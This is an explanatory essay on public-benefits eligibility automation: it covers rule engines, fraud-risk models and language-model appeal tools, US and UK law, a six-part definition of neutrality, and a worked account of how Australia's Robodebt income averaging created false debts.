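# What neutrality should mean for AI deciding eligibility for public benefits

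## How benefits are decided and where AI is used

Public benefits are payments and services that a government provides to people who meet legal conditions, such as unemployment insurance, food assistance, housing support or a disability pension. A claimant is a person who applies for or receives a benefit. An eligibility decision settles whether a claimant qualifies, or for how much. Agencies make a very large number of these decisions. About one American adult in eight drew unemployment benefits in 2020, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025), a law-journal study of automation in US benefits offices by Ho, Martin and colleagues. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) handled the claims of some 24 million people in the year to August 2024, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

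Agencies now use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), for parts of this work. What neutrality could mean for such a system depends on which part of a claim it handles. Checking a payslip against an income limit leaves little room for partiality, but guessing who might be committing fraud or ruling on why somebody quit a job leaves a lot.

### One claim from application to appeal

When a warehouse worker in an American state quits and claims unemployment insurance, she tells the state agency in her application how and why the job ended. But only a quarter of unemployed Americans applied in 2022, Ho and colleagues report, and most of the others believed they would not qualify.

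To verify the claim, the agency next notifies the employer, who gives a separate account of the departure and may dispute the claim, for instance by alleging that she left without a reason. If the accounts conflict, an adjudicator (the official who decides claims) must question one or both sides, which can take weeks. The adjudicator then decides whether she earned enough during a set period before the claim and whether she left through no fault of her own. If all goes smoothly, her first payment arrives two to three weeks after she filed.

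The earnings test is a matter of fixed entitlement. The law sets a figure, and any two careful people with the same payslips should reach the same answer. Fixed rules can still be hard to apply because there are so many. California's unemployment programme has about 3,600 separate requirements. The other test requires judgment. Suppose she quit because her employer moved her to nights while she was caring for her sick father. Caring for a sick relative can count as a no-fault reason, but someone must still judge how serious the need was and whether she could reasonably have stayed. Two honest adjudicators might disagree without either having misread the law.

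An agency cannot investigate every claim, so it selects some for review, before or after it pays. If a reviewer concludes that the agency paid too much, the agency begins to recover the debt and may take the money from later benefits, wages or tax refunds. Some of the worst failures of automation affected claimants at this stage, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS system. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS, which cost $47 million, led the state to accuse about 40,000 residents of unemployment fraud and seize millions of dollars from them. A later analysis found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong, and no person had reviewed most of the cases before the findings took effect.

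A claimant who disagrees with a decision can usually ask the agency for an internal review. In Britain and Australia, this generally has to happen before an outside tribunal will take the case. An appeal then goes to someone who did not make the original decision. In American unemployment insurance, either the worker or the employer may appeal to an administrative law judge or appeals referee, who holds a hearing.

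### Rule engines, risk models and language models

A rule engine is software that applies eligibility rules people have written as code. It suits verifying and deciding claims where entitlement is fixed. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, relies heavily on such software. The applicant enters household size and income, and the program checks them against the legal limit. Ho and colleagues note that by May 2024, 48 states could decide Medicaid applications in real time, and in 28 of them software made most of those real-time decisions. A rule engine gives the same answer to the same inputs, and an auditor can trace the answer to a line of code and a line of law. But if a programmer misreads the law, the error recurs in every claim it affects.

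A risk model is a statistical model that scores claims by how likely they are to contain error or fraud, so that staff can choose which to check. The DWP, for example, trained its Advances Model on data about past fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. The model scores each new request, and staff review those that score above a threshold. The score measures how closely a request resembles earlier cases that somebody labelled as fraud. It is not a finding about the person, and any mistakes in those labels can make it wrong. In the United States, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists a Thomson Reuters product called Unemployment Insurance Fraud Detect as in use and as materially affecting claimants' access to benefits.

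Language models, AI systems that read and write text, have entered the process at its last stage, appeals. Nevada's employment agency began working with Google in September 2023 on a tool for unemployment appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the agency holds the hearing by video and has it transcribed. The AI compares the transcript with relevant past cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision to the appeals referee, who verifies the findings and the law. Disappointing accuracy delayed the project, and AP (2026) reported the rollout only in March 2026, at a total cost of $2.6 million. By May, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, was criticising the tool, which it described as already in use and drafting rulings.

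Whether Nevada's tool "decides" anything is debatable. The Australian welfare-law scholar Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, uses the term "automated decision-making" only for systems that effectively replace a human decision, not for those that aid one. The automated Medicaid approvals meet that definition, but Nevada's tool doesn't as long as referees form their own view. Whether they do depends on how they work and can't be determined from the software.

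### What the law asks of whoever decides

Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, set requirements for benefit decisions long before computers were used to make them. The central requirement is procedural fairness, also called natural justice or, in the United States, procedural due process. It has two parts. The rule against bias bars a decider who is partial or would reasonably appear so. For example, an adjudicator whose brother owns the warehouse where the claimant worked must withdraw, even if he is fair-minded. The hearing rule requires notice of the case against a person and a chance to answer it. The agency must tell the claimant that her employer says she walked out without a reason, and must consider her reply.

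Decision-makers also have a duty to give reasons, though its scope varies between countries and often depends on a statute. Counsel explains that British benefits regulations entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision that carries a right of appeal. In practice, this duty is closely linked to the hearing rule, since claimants who don't know why they were refused can only guess at what to contest.

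The law also separates two ways of challenging a decision. In an appeal on the merits, the tribunal looks at the evidence again to decide what the right decision is, and can replace the agency's decision with its own. Carney describes this as "review of and remaking of all aspects of challenged decisions". In judicial review, a judge decides only whether the agency acted lawfully, meaning that it had the power to make the decision, read the law correctly, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that the evidence could support. A judge who would have accepted the worker's reason for quitting may still have to let the refusal stand. If the agency acted unlawfully, the court usually sends the case back for a fresh decision.

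*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a commentary on the Google project, points out that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the appeal referee's. The language model is therefore used at one of the last stages where anyone decides the facts afresh. If it summarizes testimony incorrectly and the referee misses the mistake, the error will be hard to correct later.

### Wrongful denial and wrongful payment

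An eligibility decision can go wrong in two directions.

| | The agency pays | The agency refuses, cuts or reclaims |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is entitled** | Correct payment | Wrongful denial |
| **The person is not entitled** | Wrongful payment | Correct refusal |

Wrongful denial means refusing, cutting or reclaiming a benefit the person was entitled to. Wrongful payment means paying a benefit, or an amount, the person was not entitled to. An award can also be partly right. Somebody owed $300 a week who receives $200 has been wrongfully denied $100.

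Both errors occur on a large scale. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that fraudulent unemployment payments during the pandemic totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid. Ho and colleagues report that federal reviewers found fault with 34% of food assistance denials in 2019 and 45% in 2023. Those percentages include denials with procedural defects, such as inadequate notice, so they overstate how many eligible households went without assistance.

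An agency can pay people who are ineligible or deny people who are eligible, and it can reduce both errors only with better evidence. With the same evidence, reducing one error increases the other. If the agency lowers the score at which a risk model flags a claim, it catches more fraud but also stops payments to more honest people. California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a tool from Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, had identified as potentially fraudulent. About 600,000 of them, or 55%, proved legitimate. A report of the fraud prevented would have left out these legitimate claims. A figure for overall accuracy would have hidden them by adding the two errors together, even though the errors harm different people in different ways.

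### Why agencies automate

The main argument for automation is that it could reduce delays. Early in the pandemic, the volume of regular unemployment claims in the United States was eleven to thirty-three times that of the preceding three months. Minnesota's agency had 1,500 employees and would have needed about 4,000, which its officials called impractical. Hiring had limited benefit because official training takes six to eight weeks and experienced staff have to give it. After California's agency hired extra people, certain tasks took two to five times as long.

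As a result, claimants waited longer and the quality of decisions fell. Ho and colleagues found that the share of first payments arriving within three weeks fell from roughly 90% to nearly 50%, and did not return above 80% until 2023. About 250,000 people, a tenth of initial applicants, waited more than seventy days. The share of decisions that passed the federal audit, which checks fact-finding, application of the law and written reasons, dropped from over 80% to below 60%.

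The shortage is partly a result of how agencies are funded. Federal money for running the programmes rises and falls with the number of claims, so agencies have the fewest resources just before a recession. This funding also fell by about 32% in real terms between 2010 and 2019. The shortage continued after the pandemic. In 2023 Alaska processed only 39% of food assistance applications within the legal limit of thirty days, and its officials said they had 142 adjudicators and needed nearly 200.

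This is a strong argument, because an eligible person who waits ten weeks for money has gone without it for ten weeks, even if the claim is eventually approved. It supports adding capacity, but separate evidence is needed that a given piece of software adds capacity and decides correctly. Wisconsin's experience shows why. Facing a backlog of 770,000 claims, the state worked with Google to train a model on past decisions by human adjudicators. The model scored claims that were on hold, and the agency either released the hold or left the claim for a person, so no claimant lost a benefit because of the model's score alone. Officials credited the model with clearing the backlog in a month and said that it "made no mistakes", but state auditors found projected weekly error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%, and no proper monitoring of accuracy after the initial tests. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate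 that the tool accounted for less than a quarter of the holds removed while it was running.

Backlogs continue to drive adoption. Nevada still had a backlog of more than 10,000 appeals four years after the pandemic began, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, and its tool reportedly cuts the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes. Kansas has rebuilt its unemployment system from scratch. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that machines there handle "auto-adjudication", which could mean either a rule engine or a trained model, while staff take the cases that need judgment. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2026 that AI would not replace human claims processors. Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, replied that some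 employees had reported the claims technology was producing incorrect information, according to Robles's *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026).

Nobody has a full count of these systems. California reported six high-risk systems in use in June 2026 after reporting none a year earlier. Johnson, in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, notes that several had been running for years and attributes the increase to the technology department questioning agencies more closely. The state's definition covers tools that assist or replace "human discretionary decisions", so it may leave out a rule engine that applies a fixed income limit. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the DWP had 38 active automations and that its automations had together handled 44.46 million claims. By that September, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had identified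 only nine automated welfare tools, and it rated six of them low in transparency.

Much of the spending still goes on replacing old computers, and funding for that is unreliable. In May 2025 the US Labor Department cancelled modernisation grants to the states, as Alms reported in *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025). New York is now spending $188 million to replace its decades-old unemployment system. Wooten (2026), in *New York replacing decades-old unemployment system; temporary shutdown will delay payments*, reported at the end of October that the switch would delay payments to people out of work.

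## What "neutral" could mean

"Neutral" can mean several things, and an eligibility system can be neutral in one sense and badly partial in another. The claim of the warehouse worker who quit over night shifts shows how these meanings differ. Suppose her state accepts caring for a sick parent as a reason to quit if the need was serious and she could not reasonably have stayed. She sends the agency a doctor's letter stating that her father needs someone with him overnight. She also writes, in uneven English, that she asked her supervisor for day shifts and he refused. The employer replies that she never asked and just walked out.

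### The same formula for everyone

A uniform formula addresses the complaint that human officials decide cases inconsistently. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, reports that where agencies decide cases in bulk, some adjudicators grant 3% of applications and others 88%. Immigration researchers call this "refugee roulette". Some of the gap may arise because adjudicators receive different kinds of case, but a claimant can fairly object if her result depends on who decides her case. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that a single nationwide algorithm could produce more consistent results, and that an agency may find it easier to correct one algorithm than to retrain a large staff.

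A bad formula can still be applied consistently. Imagine a rule engine that refuses every claim in which the claimant quit and the employer disputes the reason. It treats all such claimants identically, and it refuses the warehouse worker without anyone reading the doctor's letter. Michigan's MiDAS worked similarly. According to Ng, the system treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically found against the person. It applied this rule to every resident with mismatched data, and its findings were nearly always wrong. The penalty was 400% of the sum supposedly owed, plus interest.

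### Blindness to protected traits

Protected traits are characteristics, such as race, sex, religion and disability, that discrimination law forbids decision-makers to hold against people. A blind system never receives them. This is reasonable, since the warehouse worker's ethnicity has no bearing on whether her father needed her at night. But deleting a field from a form doesn't remove all the information about that trait, because her surname, her postcode or the phrasing of her statement can act as a proxy, a permitted piece of data that stands in for a protected trait. A language model that reads the whole file takes in all three.

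Ignoring protected traits can also remove information the decision needs. An agency cannot decide a disability pension claim without considering disability. If it ignored the warehouse worker's first language, it would have no reason to offer her an interpreter and might mistake clumsy wording for evasion. The list of protected traits also leaves out things that should not affect her claim, such as the size of the backlog on the day her file came up or an adjudicator's low opinion of people who leave warehouse jobs. The test is whether the law makes a fact relevant to the question being decided.

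### Equal outcomes between groups

Neutrality could also mean approving different groups at the same rate, whatever information goes into the decisions. Say 100 women and 100 men quit their jobs and claim unemployment benefits, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men have reasons the law accepts. An agency that decided every claim correctly would approve 60% of the women and 40% of the men. To approve 50% of each group, it would have to refuse ten women who were entitled to benefits and pay ten men who were not.

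So equal outcomes cannot define neutrality where each person has her own legal entitlement, but unequal outcomes are still useful evidence. If the agency approved only 40 of those women, a reviewer would want to know why, and might discover that adjudicators were discounting family care as a reason to quit. Defining neutrality as equal outcomes also requires choosing among several statistical measures of equality, which generally cannot all hold at once.

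### Indifference between paying and refusing

On a fourth view, a neutral decider favours neither approval nor denial. The main American food assistance programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), shows why this matters. States decide who qualifies for benefits that the federal government has historically paid for. Federal quality checks concentrate on overpayments and underpayments. Ho and colleagues point out that a state faces no penalty for a persistently high rate of improper denials.

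The incentive is about to grow because, under President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of benefit costs, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. States' rates for that year and 2026 will determine their first bills, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags potential problems in SNAP cases. Wrongly refusing a household adds nothing to the payment error rate, because the household receives no payment. A state could lower its rate by demanding more documents, even if some eligible people then gave up.

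Indifference alone, however, does not decide the warehouse worker's claim. If the evidence about whether she asked for day shifts is evenly balanced, somebody still has to lose. A coin toss would be indifferent, but the law uses the burden of proof, the rule that settles who must prove a fact and who loses if it stays unproved. Benefit laws are not indifferent themselves. The Social Security Act makes federal payments to a state's unemployment programme conditional on methods "reasonably calculated to insure full payment of unemployment compensation when due", which favours making sure that entitled people get their money. A neutral decider follows whatever preference the law contains and adds no other.

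### Freedom from ideology

US federal purchasing has an official definition of neutrality. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and not slant their answers towards any ideological dogma. The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

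In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies. They must obtain basic documents from each vendor, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and known risks. They may also request the results of bias tests, such as those that give a model paired prompts on political topics. The instructions lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

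Federal agencies have carried this out unevenly. The Department of Energy (2026) wrote the principles into its purchasing rules in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause this autumn that mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" along with the ban on partisan judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that vendors need only make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, although the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon, by contrast, reminded its buyers in an October 20 memo that both principles are mandatory and supplied template contract language, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

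Critics doubt that anyone can enforce the standard. A Brookings Institution commentary questions what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation was among those that warned OMB that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was neither objective nor neutral, but the administration kept expanding the use of Grok.

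The order would do little for the warehouse worker even if agencies enforced it perfectly, because it covers only federal purchases and a state handles her claim. It comes somewhat closer to covering a veteran's claim for a federal benefit, but it concerns language models, and OMB lets agencies decide whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI. The order also creates no right that a claimant could enforce in court. And in a benefits office, the "end user" would usually be the official. If an agency instructed its model to treat everyone who quits to care for a relative as untrustworthy, the exception would seem to apply as long as the official could see that instruction, though the claimant might never learn of it.

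Ideology is still a risk. A model that assumes most welfare claimants are honest could read the same doctor's letter differently from one that assumes most are idle. But many mistakes in claims have nothing to do with politics. A summary that omits the letter harms the worker just as much as a biased reading of it, and a test on paired political questions would not catch the omission. OMB concedes in a footnote that it expects truth-seeking to matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same is surely true of a tool that summarises claim files.

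### The neutral civil servant

Ho and colleagues trace American law's attempts to secure neutral benefits staff, which long predate the demand for neutral software. The Social Security Act of 1935 left the hiring of state benefits officials to the states, and as of 1936 only four states required civil service appointments in their unemployment programmes. Reports followed of payments delayed by weeks and jobs given as political favours. In January 1939 President Roosevelt told Congress that "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" had done harm in some states. Congress amended the Act that year to require merit staffing, the practice of hiring and keeping officials for their ability. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal personnel office took over the standards, which also protect staff from "coercion for partisan political purposes". In 1977 Congress extended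 merit staffing to the officials who certify food assistance applicants.

Merit staffing protects adjudicators from political pressure, which the other meanings of neutrality overlook. An adjudicator who expects to lose her job after the next election if she approves too many claims will find it hard to weigh a doctor's letter fairly. But this protection does not ensure accurate decisions. The federal audit counts a state's unemployment decisions as acceptable if 75% of a sample pass, and states met that standard only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019.

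How these rules apply to software is unsettled. A January 2021 Labor Department letter reserves analyzing facts and making the decision for merit staff, and it prohibits automated findings of fraud or overpayment. But the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states decide certain issues automatically, as long as the facts "lead to only one conclusion". In SNAP, federal officials read the regulations as requiring a merit-staffed worker to make the final decision in every case.

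Those protections are now under political pressure. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026), a memo sent to state agencies in May, cites federal guidance that gives states discretion over staffing where no other rule requires a particular method. A bill in the House of Representatives, the *SNAP Staffing Flexibility Act of 2025*, would let contractors certify applicants as long as the contract gives no incentive to delay decisions or deny benefits. A Senate bill, the *SNAP Staffing Flexibility Act of 2026*, followed in June. That month, APHSA (2026), an association of human services agencies, listed SNAP staffing flexibility among the provisions of the House farm bill. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) objects that the farm bill proposal would also weaken federal oversight, because hiring contractors would no longer count as a "major change" that triggers review.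 Under the House staffing bill, contractors would have no financial reason to refuse applicants, but they would lack the job security that protects public employees from political pressure.

### A working definition

Legal doctrine already combines the sound parts of these ideas. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The Court required an impartial decider who relies only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and who gives reasons. British and Australian courts can set aside a decision if the official took an irrelevant consideration into account. From such doctrine comes a definition with six requirements. An eligibility decision is neutral if:

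1. it follows the law and the evidence;
2. legally irrelevant facts make no difference to it;
3. whoever makes it has no stake in the result;
4. what the claimant says can change it;
5. it rests on the reasons given for it;
6. it matches the decisions in like cases.

The second requirement has an exact form. Let *r* be the relevant record, meaning the evidence that bears on the legal conditions for the benefit. Let *x* and *x′* be two versions of everything else about the case, and let *f* be the procedure that turns a file into a decision. Then for every record and every pair of irrelevant facts,

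*f*(*r*, *x*) = *f*(*r*, *x′*).

For the warehouse worker, *r* contains her payslips, the doctor's letter and both accounts of the conversation about shifts. Her surname and the length of the agency's backlog belong in *x*. A counterfactual test of the equation runs the same case twice, with one fact in *x* changed, and compares the results. A language model may answer differently on two runs of an identical file, so its probability of reaching each decision has to stay the same when *x* changes.

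The law determines what belongs in *r* and what belongs in *x*, and a statistical pattern cannot change that. Late-night applications might contain more fraud than others, but when a woman applied is not evidence that she lied about her father.

A system that refuses everybody satisfies the equation, so the first requirement is also needed. Irrelevant facts can distort the record before anyone makes a decision. If an interviewer asks fluent English speakers three follow-up questions and asks the warehouse worker none, her record will be thinner, and the result will be unfair even if *f* treats all records evenly. The sixth requirement is needed because the equation describes one procedure, but agencies employ many adjudicators and update their software. Treating like cases alike means that two deciders, or two versions of a model, should reach the same result on the same relevant record.

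An agency gets its power from the law, so it may pay or refuse only on the conditions the law sets. A decision therefore needs support from facts that bear on those conditions, or on how far to trust the evidence about them, and no other facts should influence it. These are the definition's first two requirements. The third concerns deciders who gain from a refusal. They have a motive from outside the record, and others can rarely tell how much it influenced their judgment, so it is safer to exclude them.

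The fourth requirement assumes that agency files are often incomplete or wrong and that the claimant often knows what is missing. If nothing the worker could say about the shift request would change the outcome, the agency is deciding only on the information it already has. The fifth is needed because neither the worker nor a tribunal can tell whether the agency met the other requirements if the stated reasons differ from the ones that produced the result. The sixth is needed because the law means the same thing for every claimant. If two cases match in every relevant respect but end differently, either one decision is mistaken, or the law permitted both answers and something outside the law determined which one was given.

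### Harsh laws, vague laws and claimants who need help

That argument depends on the law deserving to be followed. The Trump administration is planning a SNAP rule change that the government estimates could end eligibility for about 6.3 million people by fiscal year 2029, according to PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026). About 5.5 million people had already lost SNAP benefits over the past year. If the change takes effect, a system that meets all six requirements will accurately refuse the people the new rule excludes, give them honest reasons and show no favouritism, but those people seem to have little reason to admire that.

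Neutrality describes how an agency applies a law, not whether the law is good. An official who quietly softens a harsh rule helps the claimants she meets and likes, but the same freedom lets a colleague toughen a generous one. Applying a rule evenly also makes it clearer that lawmakers caused the hardship, so voters know whom to blame. "The law" includes constitutions and anti-discrimination statutes, so an agency that evenly carries out an unlawful order still fails the first requirement.

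This does not fully answer the objection. Officials who stall or look the other way have sometimes been the only relief from a cruel rule, and software can remove that relief from every case at once. If a law is unjust enough, applying it neutrally makes things worse because the injustice is carried out more efficiently. Neutrality is a virtue only where the law is tolerably just, and whoever chooses to automate a law is still responsible for that choice.

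A different criticism is that the law often doesn't settle the answer. Two adjudicators could agree on every detail of the warehouse worker's nights and still disagree about whether she could "reasonably" have stayed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law. Critics argue that the decision then depends on somebody's values, and that calling it "neutral" hides whose. Software makes those values easier to hide. A model trained on past decisions can pick up the leanings of past adjudicators, and a language model may have leanings from its training that nobody at the agency chose.

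The critics are right that nobody can settle such cases without a value judgment. But vague words still exclude many answers. No fair reading of "serious" excludes a man who needs someone with him every night. Where the wording doesn't settle a case, neutrality requires a person with legal authority to make the value judgment openly, for instance in published guidance or an appeal ruling, and every decider to apply it to everyone. The federal order on AI usefully tolerates judgments that are open to view, but claimants would have to be able to see them too. The 2012 unemployment handbook was more cautious and limited automation to issues with only one possible conclusion. Ho and colleagues think that limit would be very hard to enforce.

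The last objection is that people in hardship need help more than they need even-handedness. One in three SNAP applicants is refused for procedural reasons rather than ineligibility, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. A commonly cited barrier is the required interview, which agencies often hold only during working hours. An official who just waited for each applicant to produce the right form would treat all these people equally and still refuse them.

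But that official would also fail the first requirement, because she would be deciding on evidence she knew to be incomplete. An official can help a claimant prove her case and remain neutral, so long as others in the same position get the same help. This usually wrongs nobody, because most benefit claims have no opposing party. Unemployment insurance is an exception, so the employer must have a chance to respond to any evidence the help turns up. An adjudicator can phone the warehouse worker to ask whether she has a text message about the day shifts, but the adjudicator cannot invent one. She also cannot approve a worker who left only because he disliked nights, even if he is just as far behind on his rent. He may need emergency aid with its own eligibility rules, or a more generous law.

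## Deciding on law and evidence, and how Robodebt failed

The agency cannot invent evidence against the warehouse worker any more than an adjudicator can invent evidence for her. To meet the first requirement of a neutral decision, the agency needs evidence of the particular fact that the statute makes decisive.

It is easy to collect good evidence of the wrong fact. The employer's attendance records prove that the worker stopped coming in on a certain Tuesday. But her claim depends on why she quit, and the records would look the same whether she left to nurse her father or because she was bored. They can't help anyone choose between those explanations. In general, an item of evidence *E* supports a fact *F* only if *E* is likelier to turn up when *F* is true than when it is false:

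P(*E* | *F*) > P(*E* | not *F*).

The burden of proof depends on who is asking for money. Someone who applies for a benefit usually has to show that she qualifies, but an agency that demands money back has to show that it paid her something she was not entitled to. If neither side can find her payslips, the agency has not proved a debt.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on evidence of the wrong fact and wrongly placed the burden of proof on benefit recipients. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

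### From tax record to debt

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, the amount of many benefits depends on what a person earned in each fortnight, so people get help when they have no work, even if they earned well earlier in the year. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency run by the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each worker, usually as one total for the year or for a period of employment.

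The department had compared these two sets of records for years. Each year it gave compliance officers about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department considered raising a debt only after these checks.

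Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped most of the investigation. The Commission's report describes a process that ran roughly like this:

1. Software compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Often that period was the whole financial year.
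4. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department then took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Robodebt was a rule engine without machine learning, and its central operation was division. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years (all sums here are in Australian dollars). The first plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

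The designers meant to keep staff out of the process, so they left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and managers told officers to send callers back to the website. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the account of a Centrelink worker who told the press in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence recipients had already supplied. The worker also warned that the software sometimes counted income from one job twice, which the Commission confirmed and traced to failures in matching employers' names.

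### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year. His job ends, he earns nothing for the other 13, and he claims a benefit. It pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. For an income *y* between $100 and $1,300, the benefit is therefore

*b*(*y*) = 600 − 0.5 × (*y* − 100).

He truthfully reports no income and receives $600 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $7,800, which is exactly what the law gives him.

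His former employer has told the tax office that it paid him $26,000 and employed him for the whole year. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns him $1,000 in every fortnight. On that income his benefit would have been only $150, so he appears to have been overpaid by $450 each time. He owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, and the penalty adds another $585.

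Two other people earned $26,000 that year, as he did. One earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight and correctly received a $150 top-up each fortnight. The other worked the same 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, but claimed the benefit during them and hid his wages.

| | Benefit received | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest, worked half the year** | $7,800 | $0 | $5,850 |
| **Honest, steady earner** | $3,900 | $0 | $0 |
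| **Hid his wages** | $7,800 | $7,800 | $5,850 |

The honest man and the cheat each earned $26,000 and declared nothing, so their tax records are identical and they end up with the same debt. A tax record is good evidence of what a person earned in a year, but the statute bases entitlement on what they earned each fortnight.

Averaging also tends to overstate the income of people on benefits. It adds income in fortnights when someone earns less than his average and hides income in fortnights when he earns more. These errors might largely cancel out if people were equally likely to be on benefits in both kinds of fortnight. But people claim when they lose work, so the fortnights they spend on benefits are mostly the ones below their average. The man in the example had his higher-earning fortnights before he claimed, when he received no benefit that a correction could increase. Someone who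 received a part payment all year, while his earnings rose and fell, could see errors in both directions.

Averaging therefore favoured some people over others with the same annual pay, although the software applied it identically to everyone. It does not harm the steady earner, but the man whose job ended gets a bill for almost $6,000. Irregular earnings were common among benefit recipients. In the first class action judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) wrote that it should have been obvious to senior officials and the minister that many recipients had casual, part-time or intermittent work. The department's own 2015 pilot also implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

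### Making recipients disprove the debt

Under the old practice, an officer who suspected an overpayment had to find out whether there was one. Under Robodebt, the department presented a figure and the recipient had to refute it, sometimes for pay periods five years earlier. When the scheme began, the department's website told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some people were embarrassed to tell an old boss they had been on welfare.

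The department was much better placed than recipients to get the records. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had legal power to request or compel the documents it was asking recipients to find. It had routinely used its powers to get pay details from employers. When it stopped making those inquiries, it left many more cases without evidence, and it then decided those cases against the recipient.

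Many recipients never knew that Centrelink had asked them for information. Its letters went to the last postal address or online account on file, even if the benefit had ended years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Deanna Amato, a local government employee, found out about her alleged debt in January 2019, when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. According to Carney (2019), the agency claimed she owed $2,754 from a study benefit in 2012 and had written to her old address. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

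The penalty had even less support. To charge it, the department needed to show that a person had failed to report a change in income, which is a breach of the law and more serious than an overpayment. Internal legal advice later appeared to assume that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something. By that reasoning, the man in the example would have been in breach even though he had reported his income correctly every fortnight.

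### Warnings, tribunal losses and the *Amato* orders

Officials had warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

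In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing that proposal. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The anti-corruption commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It sent neither case to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

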